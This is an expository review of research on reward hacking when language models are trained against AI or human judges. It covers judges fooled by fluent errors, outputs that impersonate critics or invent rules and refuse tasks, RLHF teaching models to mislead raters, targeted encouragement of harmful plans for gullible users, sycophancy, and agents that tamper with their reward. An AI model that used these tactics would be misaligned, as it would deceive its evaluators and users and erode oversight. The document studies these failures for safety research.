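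Open-ended requests such as essays have no answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a substitute for ground truth, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used a large reward model. They trained smaller models to predict its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against these smaller judges. When the judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge but poor scores from gpt-oss-120b. With larger judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked higher and declined later. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline.

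Without ground truth, developers can't see where the model's actual performance peaks. The judge's score rises both before and after that peak, so they can't use it to decide when to stop training.

### Wrong answers that read well

The simplest way for a policy to gain from a judge's mistakes is to write an ordinary solution with an error that the judge overlooks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows this with small models. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge almost five times the policy's size accepted the answer. This is error exploitation, because the text contains nothing meant to change how the judge reads it.

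Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against frozen judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33 per cent of held-out problems before training. An answer counts as accepted if its score passes a threshold, which Wang set so that each judge initially accepts 80 per cent of correct answers.

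| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The weakest judges accepted nearly half of all wrong answers at the start, so training could reinforce such answers immediately, without first having to discover which ones would be accepted. With the 1.5B judge, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 45 per cent to about 72.5 per cent, halfway to 100, in about 20 steps, or roughly 1,300 outputs.

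Within a family of models, the larger judge was fooled less, but three judges of similar size from different families accepted 47, 76 and 89 per cent of wrong answers by the end of training. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end. Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang's results suggest that the judge's quality may matter more than the gap between judge and policy, though 12 combinations of policy and judge are too few to separate these explanations.

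### Telling the judge what to conclude

In the DeepMind experiment, the policy did more than make fluent mistakes. In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch we learn only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon.

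The policy's solution counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, because each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or already done, and assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. That assumption is wrong because letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the subsets gives 704.

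After its solution, the policy wrote several paragraphs in other voices. An imaginary critic went through the argument and concluded that "Bob can't find flaws", and an imaginary judge found the logic clean. The real judge then restated the argument and declared it sound. The restatement put letter 9 last, whereas the policy had put it first. The judge did not notice that these were two different orders, a possibility the policy had also missed.

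By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the policy's outputs contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60 per cent, almost all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the difference must have come from its inputs. Most likely, the policy was steering the assessments by supplying a finished verdict that the judge could adopt. Clearer solutions could also have shortened the assessments, but accuracy was falling and the judge was increasingly repeating the policy's own steps.

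The policy's instructions make the impersonation less surprising. Even in runs without Bob, they included statements that a judge "must be convinced" and that an opponent called Bob would look for errors, so the policy didn't have to infer that it had a judge. The instructions probably also made sentences about judges and critics more common at the start of training, which gave training more of them to select from. But they didn't include a request to write anyone's verdict, and the judge's instructions were to ignore persuasive language.

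Liu and colleagues found a more drastic kind of steering when they gave their judges time to reason. A policy with 8 billion parameters, trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, seemed to avoid the usual decline. Its rating from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. The researchers read the outputs and found that the policy had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, cited a made-up rule against such essays, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. gpt-oss-120b treated the made-up rule as real and gave top marks for obeying it.

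In this case the supposed ground truth failed along with the judge, and only people reading the outputs discovered the failure. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn it about this trick, but the model still didn't detect it.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed rival, the policy scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and slightly behind the leader, o3. It scored 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another policy, trained against a judge that compares two responses, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts. Its outputs included requirements that the user had never stated and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked the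 rival down for ignoring them.

Judges that had learned to reason without seeing the large model's reasoning produced the ordinary rise and fall, so the successful judges had probably copied some of the large model's weaknesses along with its way of thinking. Policies trained from two other starting models didn't reach the same level on the benchmark, which suggests that the starting model affects whether a policy learns the strategy. In the successful run, the ratings rose sharply only after more than 700,000 outputs. A developer who stopped after 500 steps would have seen slow improvement and no sign of the later rise.

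A judge's agreement with ground truth on ordinary outputs would not have given a warning either. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than the 4B reasoning judge did (0.88 versus 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet training against the 14B judge led to a policy that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly, while training against the 4B judge led to one that fooled it.

### Judges that change along with the policy

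A system can have a lasting influence on its judge only if the judge can change. In the main experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, the model being trained was also the judge, so every training step changed the judge too. They also tried a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge and found little difference in accuracy. This is mild evidence that the trained model gained nothing extra from being able to change its judge, at least on word problems with short answers.

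*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used a judge of this kind where right answers are harder to define. The researchers extracted 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. For each dilemma, a logic program confirmed that two duties couldn't both be fulfilled. The model Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair in both orders, and arguments that won more comparisons earned higher scores. The researchers hoped that a model trained to argue well would also judge well.

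They tested the trained policy on separate collections of moral questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Policy sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Policy accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Policy picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

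The policy became more decisive and consistent, but its judgement didn't improve. It learned a style of writing that used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "though" less often. Of the stylistic features measured, words like "must" were most strongly linked to a high score. Someone who checked only whether the verdicts stayed the same when the order changed would have concluded that training had worked. Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced the order effect further, to 2.1 per cent, but made the model much more likely to accept the user's framing.

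This is a subtle kind of error exploitation. When people wrote the arguments, the judge usually agreed with human raters about which was better, so it wasn't simply a bad judge of arguments. The researchers wanted better moral judgement, but the score rewarded a style that sounded like good moral judgement.

The judge changed during training, though apparently not in the policy's favour. On pairs where it reached a clear preference both before and after training, it agreed with human raters about 82 per cent of the time in both cases. But the share of pairs on which it reached no clear preference rose from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent. The training method also didn't reward the policy for influencing the judge's later comparisons, because each argument earned credit only for its own.

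Each version of this experiment ran only once, on one small model, and no human rated the trained policy's arguments. No run used a fixed judge, so the style may have come from rewarding argument quality in general rather than from self-judging.

### Adding an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a remedy. A critic reads the policy's solution and argues against it before the judge decides. If the policy's score is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. One model plays both roles and learns from both. After training, developers keep only the first solution, so the critic's sole purpose is to make the score more accurate.

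With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for training on the judge alone and 77.3 per cent for training on true answers, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more training steps than it did without a critic, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. The policy no longer impersonated anyone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The two-point difference in peaks is less certain than the difference in what happened afterwards. The results come from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on true answers, and the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

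In early experiments without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. This was probably because the critic won whether or not a solution was correct, so correct and incorrect solutions earned the same low score and the policy could not learn to prefer correct ones.

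The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for any excess. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. A 100-word critique still carries about 260 bits, far more than the lengths Christiano considered safe. The limit seems to have worked because it removed the feature that the judge overrated, and a judge with a different weakness might need a different restriction. Another drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

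Even with a limit, the critic wasn't honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it got no reward for doing so, and it eventually behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. Some of its objections were sound. In one case it pointed out that the policy's supposed minimum was at a value the variables could never reach, and the judge ruled correctly. But in another case it made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

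Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, to see whether debate would help a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the policy reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic alone. The extra reply did not help the normal judge.

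The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. The policy replied with capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when both sides argued aggressively than when it heard only the critic.

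Persuading the judge of the truth was harder than exploiting its mistakes. When the researchers rewarded a critic only if the judge reached the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly, even though the same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

Other remedies did worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one sped up hacking, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline. Using critics that didn't learn alongside the policy was no better than using no critic.

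### Which gains last?

As with debate, training with an AI judge produced a real, lasting improvement in an experiment by Rentschler and Roberts. They gave the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training problems, without identifying those problems to the policy. Without any answers, a long training run had ended in collapse. Accuracy stayed high throughout the same length of training when the judge had answers for 10 per cent of the problems, and slipped slightly when it had them for only 1 per cent.

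The form of the score may explain why so few answers are enough. The score is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", so the policy gains only ln(0.99/0.9) ≈ 0.1 points by persuading a judge that is already 90 per cent sure to become 99 per cent sure. But if the judge has the correct answer and gives a wrong solution a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the policy loses about 7 points. A single problem with a known answer could then count for about as much as 70 without one.

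Some reports of success are inconclusive because they measure success only with the judge. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge is given a source document and a scoring guide, while the policy is given only the question. The policy's score improved on both training and held-out questions, which shows that it hadn't merely memorised responses. However, the researchers didn't independently check the judge, and in the DeepMind experiment the held-out score also rose while accuracy fell.

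Kenton and colleagues found that learning to satisfy a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. The policy did much better on training problems than on held-out ones when it learned from true answers, but the gap was small when it learned from the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same for every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy can learn to hack the judge from fairly few problems. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the policy hacked the judge sooner.

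### Early and late training

These results give some support to the view that a judge mostly rewards good work at first and that hacking comes later. The best evidence comes from a test in which Kenton and colleagues instructed the policy to give convincing but wrong answers. Its accuracy was very low at first, but training on the judge's score taught it to ignore the instruction. In the runs with the weakened judge, this took about a fifth of the training steps. With the normal judge, the policy then reached about the same peak accuracy as one with ordinary instructions. At that stage, solving the problem was evidently an easier way to score well than deceiving the judge.

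Wang's experiments show that this early phase isn't guaranteed. No combination of policy and judge raised held-out accuracy by more than 4 percentage points, and under the weaker judges it soon fell. Accuracy on the training problems rose at first, but mainly because the policies became more consistent in giving answers they already favoured. During training, a policy picks its words partly at random, so it sometimes misses an answer that it would get right by always choosing the most probable word. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points with random choices but by only 3.5 points with the most probable words, too little to distinguish from chance.

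Training on true answers had the same effect at that stage, so an early rise doesn't show whether the judge provides a good training signal. By step 150, the larger policy had gained 5.4 points from training on true answers. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with true answers, so its lack of progress under a judge can't be attributed to the judge.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we treat the score as the answer's quality plus the judge's error. Training increases both from the first step, in proportion to how much each can add. A policy that starts at 30 per cent accuracy but can reach 90 gains mostly from better answers until it nears that limit. A policy that starts near its limit, with a judge that accepts 45 per cent of wrong answers, gains mostly from the judge's errors from the start. So we can't define "early" as a number of steps. The DeepMind policy was impersonating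 judges in most of its outputs before a third of its training was over.

This doesn't explain why accuracy falls after the peak instead of levelling off, and Kenton and colleagues say they lack a detailed explanation. One possibility is that once persuasive text gets a favourable verdict whether or not the answer is correct, the score no longer rewards the habits that produced correct answers, and further updates erode them.

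Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained on a judge's score alone learned to hack the judge. They hypothesise that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. The experiments so far are consistent with this, but all of them used judges with substantial error rates and policies much weaker than the strongest current models. With Wang's best judge, the smaller policy's accuracy stayed at its starting level for 150 steps while the judge accepted more and more wrong answers, so it is unclear whether accuracy would have fallen with further training.

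### What a frozen judge can show about aims

The frozen judges couldn't be lastingly influenced, so the absence of lasting influence in these experiments isn't evidence that policies avoid it. The experiments also can't show that a policy has become world-directed. Because *J(o)* stayed fixed, the fall in accuracy shows only that training began rewarding different properties of the output, even when the texts addressed the judge or invented rules for it.

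Output-direction of this sort does not make a system useful or safe. A policy that has learned to refuse every essay is useless, and one that writes convincing proofs of false results could mislead readers it never encountered in training. But neither policy has gained anything by changing what happens outside the evaluation.

In the transcripts for the letter problem, the policy wrote about what the judge would find easy to follow and about being rewarded. It may have written these sentences because it predicts their effect on a reader, or merely because similar sentences scored well before. With the judge fixed, either kind of policy would produce the same text and earn the same score.

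An experimenter could test whether the trained policy writes its imaginary verdicts out of habit or chooses its words according to who will read them. The experimenter would tell the policy that a simple program will compare the final number with the correct answer and that nobody will read the rest. If the policy writes the verdicts out of habit, it would keep writing them. If it drops them, and brings them back when the instructions mention a judge again, it is choosing its words for its reader. That would show that it can adapt its influence to a new reader without further training, but not that it cares what happens after the verdict.

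## Does the same happen when the judge is a person?

People make different mistakes from AI judges. Several judge models accepted a blank space as the solution to a mathematics problem, which few people would do. A person who reads fifty assessments that open with the same compliment will probably tire of it, whereas a frozen judge model gives the fiftieth as much credit as the first. But people have moods and beliefs, remember what they read and act on it, so lasting influence becomes possible, as well as error exploitation and steering.

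Whether training can favour lasting influence on people depends on how their verdicts are used. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters score or compare a batch of outputs, developers fit a reward model to the ratings, and the policy trains against that frozen model. Because the reward model is frozen, the policy gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, but it can exploit errors that the model shares with people. Developers can also collect reactions such as a thumbs-up from users of a deployed system, then retrain the system and deploy it again. Here the judges are the people the system advises, and the conversation gives the system information about them.

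### Raters who check answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy that has learned to score well with a reward model also fools people. They used two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. For the programs, a program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest available tests. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

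People then evaluated outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, evaluated the story answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each.

| Task | Change in share of outputs people approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
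|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the outputs were correct. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed all of them. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't careless. This is error exploitation, because they checked the work in their usual way and the faults were where they didn't look.

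The story results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs may explain much of the effect. The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so training couldn't reward correct answers and could only make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

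They then gave the whole story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the score rose. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their comparison doesn't quite support this, because the newer model lacked the same information and its accuracy didn't fall. They also didn't repeat the study with people, so we don't know whether the retrained models' wrong answers would have misled anyone.

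Wen's team replied that they had limited the judges' information on purpose, because real evaluators can't read everything either. The paper hadn't explained this choice, and the choice narrows the finding to judges who can't see the evidence they would need. Some reviewers are in that position, such as an engineer who approves a footbridge assessment without opening the load calculations.

The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut about a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs. But the two easy tests were a realistic substitute for a human judge, because their verdicts correlated with the evaluators' almost as strongly (0.59) as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other's (0.63). The policy therefore seems to have learned from a fixed substitute to exploit a weakness that people share. With only ten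 evaluators, though, the rise in their error rate is barely significant (p = 0.049).

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar combination of effects. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received an evaluator's top rating, up 48 per cent from the baseline. On one benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

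### Users whom the policy can tell apart

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, so it is a good test of whether a narrow channel keeps influence small. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on such ratings from users simulated by a second model. In each round of training, the updated chat model held new conversations.

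| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
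| Political questions | The user asks about a contested topic | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The starting model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well, but it began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned to give them.

The booking assistant exploits an error by users, who can't see that the tool failed and rate the reply as if the booking had gone through. Action advice comes closer to lasting influence. The policy's first message changes what the user does, and the result affects the user's later rating. But this happens within a conversation of two exchanges, and the simulated users had a good experience if they went ahead, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the policy didn't become significantly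 more harmful. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about influence that takes weeks to affect ratings.

In these first runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. For therapy conversations, the researchers also tested mixed populations in which most users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful replies, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice.

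A small calculation shows why training favours targeting susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement raises their ratings by 1 point but lowers everyone else's by 0.1. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.078, so training would select against it. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.02. The majority's good judgement therefore protects the minority only if the policy can't tell the two groups apart. The policy identifies susceptible users from the prompt, which carries far more information than the one-bit rating.

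Targeting also makes the problem hard to notice. When 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 30 randomly chosen conversations has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user. The policy trained with that share of susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

The targeting experiment is a version of the counterfactual test. When the researchers changed only the description of the user, from independent to gullible, the trained policy's advice changed, so its advice depends on who will rate it. This doesn't show that the policy predicts ratings, because a learned rule to encourage gullible people would produce the same replies. When the researchers let the policy reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing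 to the user's well-being, so a monitor that searched the reasoning for a plan to win ratings would mostly have found expressions of concern.

The researchers tried two countermeasures, with mixed results. First, they added ordinary safety-training examples to each round, up to 75 per cent of the data. This barely reduced the harmful advice in therapy talk, but it improved the policy's scores on the safety tests, which would have misled a developer into thinking the policy was safer than it was. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the policy from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising.

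The main limitation is that a language model played all the users. The prompt also stated each user's traits, and for susceptible users these implied that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Targeting still appeared when the prompt distinguished the two groups without mentioning gullibility. A deployed system would usually have to infer such traits from what a person writes and would make more mistakes.

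### Real users

Williams and colleagues thought an experiment with real users would be costly and might be unethical. Two companies have since described what happened when they trained on real users' reactions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot users would mark with a heart emoji. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies receive one. The researchers then trained versions of Llama 3 70B on a weighted mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

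In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the weight of 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and the weight of 0.3 by 28 per cent. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the larger increase means about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. The tone became noticeably more bubbly, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, the policy began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart as they close a conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to score farewells higher.

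The policy trained against a frozen model of users, and in the live test real users gave its replies more hearts. At least part of what it learned therefore worked on people, which Williams and colleagues could not show. But more hearts could also mean that some replies were more pleasant to read and no worse.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also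 thought that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. The account gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from user ratings.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Staff then watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday.

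The trial with users was a poor check on training that had used their ratings, because users' liking for agreement affected both. The expert testers were more independent judges, since their task was to assess whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, not whether they enjoyed the conversation.

Chandna and colleagues criticize the study with paid evaluators, but they accept that training on user feedback has created incentives for production systems to mislead people. They consider user feedback importantly different from feedback given by paid evaluators.

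### What models can do when asked to persuade

Current models can persuade people more effectively than the simulated therapist's simple encouragement might suggest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

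The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and randomly chosen laypeople by 4.7. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked with an AI system gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked with a professional canvasser.

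The AI systems' advantage depended on how much they wrote. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did only as well as debaters with extra coaching, at nearly 10 points. A system limited this way wrote about 350 words over a whole conversation, about a third of the length of the footbridge assessment. Cutting the text to this length removed less than a third of the influence.

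Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. The number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in effect between groups of persuaders, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the impression that the partner had lied was 0.05. A reviewer who doesn't look up an assessment's references may be no better at spotting invented ones.

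When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But these people had usually discussed a topic only briefly, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. A reviewer who reads the same policy's work every week is in a situation closer to repeated conversations.

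All of these models had instructions to persuade, with a strategy that had worked well in earlier research. The results therefore show how much a model can influence people when it tries to, but not how often it would try when its task is to assess a footbridge, or whether training on scores would make it try more often. The size of the effect may also be different for a footbridge, because an engineer can recalculate a load, whereas people can't settle a policy question in 14 minutes.

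Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, come closer to the case of an AI system being judged. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for one side of a policy question. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Comparing the two conditions separates what the model does when instructed from what it does by itself to reach a goal.

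How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't reliably predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. So developers can't count flattering or alarming phrases in a policy's outputs to infer how strongly those outputs influence readers. Results also differed between topics and countries, so findings from one group of people may not hold for another.

Even the condition without manipulative instructions gave the model a goal concerning the participant, whereas training on judged deliverables gives the policy only a task and a score. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence for that case, because nobody had asked the model to convince anyone and its wrong programs still became harder to catch. The persuasion experiments suggest that a policy could gain much more if training also led it to address the reader's opinions.

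### How well are human judges protected?

Expert reviewers know which errors to look for, which should reduce what a policy can gain by hiding them. But the students who checked programs were experienced too, and the policy's wrong programs still passed their tests. The students had ten minutes each, while the people who supplied ground truth had no time limit and wrote an average of 34 tests per problem, so the judge and ground truth differed largely in effort. An expert who only skims an assessment may be little better than a layperson at catching hidden errors.

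Three minutes spent on an assessment leaves little opportunity to change a reviewer's outlook, and any change will probably fade. But the reviewer also has little time to check the calculations, so it is easier to influence them by exploiting errors. Developers may prefer short reviews if they worry mainly about lasting influence, but they need longer ones if they want correct assessments.

Averaging the scores of many independent raters reduces errors that differ between people, but not errors they share. If each rater's error varies independently by 1 point, the average of 25 raters varies by 0.2. If all 25 overrate a confident tone by half a point, their average is also half a point too high. Susceptibility to persuasion appears to be widespread. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and in 45 of them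 the AI systems were significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders.

Anonymity also protects raters. The targeting that Williams and colleagues observed requires information about the individual. As they point out, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its output, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Raters lose this protection when they talk to the model themselves, because their messages reveal information about them.

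The most direct protection against lasting influence is to have the reviewer score an assessment immediately and to base the text's reward in training on that score alone. Nothing the reviewer does later can then make the policy more likely to produce that text. None of these studies found a policy that had learned to change its judges to earn higher scores weeks later, but in none of them could a policy have gained from doing so.

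Developers also base some decisions on how models affect users later. In trials of new models, OpenAI compares how much people use each model as well as how they rate it. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A model that made people depend on it could do well on such measures. Choosing between a few versions is weak selection compared with about 10,000 training steps, but it does favor a version that happens to have more lasting influence.

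In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o episode on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Asking for ratings later gives users time to find out that the advice was bad, but the system can also use that time to change what will satisfy them. If training credits the system with the later rating, it can reward that change.

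## Does learning to please a judge lead to acting on the judge by other means?

A policy that falsely claims an independent office has verified its load calculations misleads its judge only through the text it submits. Suppose developers then give the policy access to the firm's computers, which hold the scoring guide for assessments. The policy could keep writing misleading texts, or it could change the guide. If training on scores makes a policy likely to change the guide, developers can't treat it as tool-like, because it will act on whatever produces the score. If training only leads it to write misleading texts, the harm comes from bad assessments and from people believing them.

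The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward hacking, in which a score rises without the intended improvement, as "highly generalizable". This can mean that a system reuses the same tricks on new problems, as DeepMind's policy did on mathematics problems it had never seen. That makes its answers unreliable but involves no new kind of action. It can also mean that a system moves from misleading text to tampering, which would be much more serious.

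### Why an advanced agent might pursue the reward itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would go from learning to please its judge to acting on the judge by other means. Their agent has to learn its goal from the rewards it observes. In their example, a magic box displays a number that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can hypothesize that its goal is a high number on the box or that its goal is a high reading from the camera.

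As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. By Bayes' rule, the agent's relative confidence in them then never changes:

P(camera | data) / P(box | data) = P(camera) / P(box).

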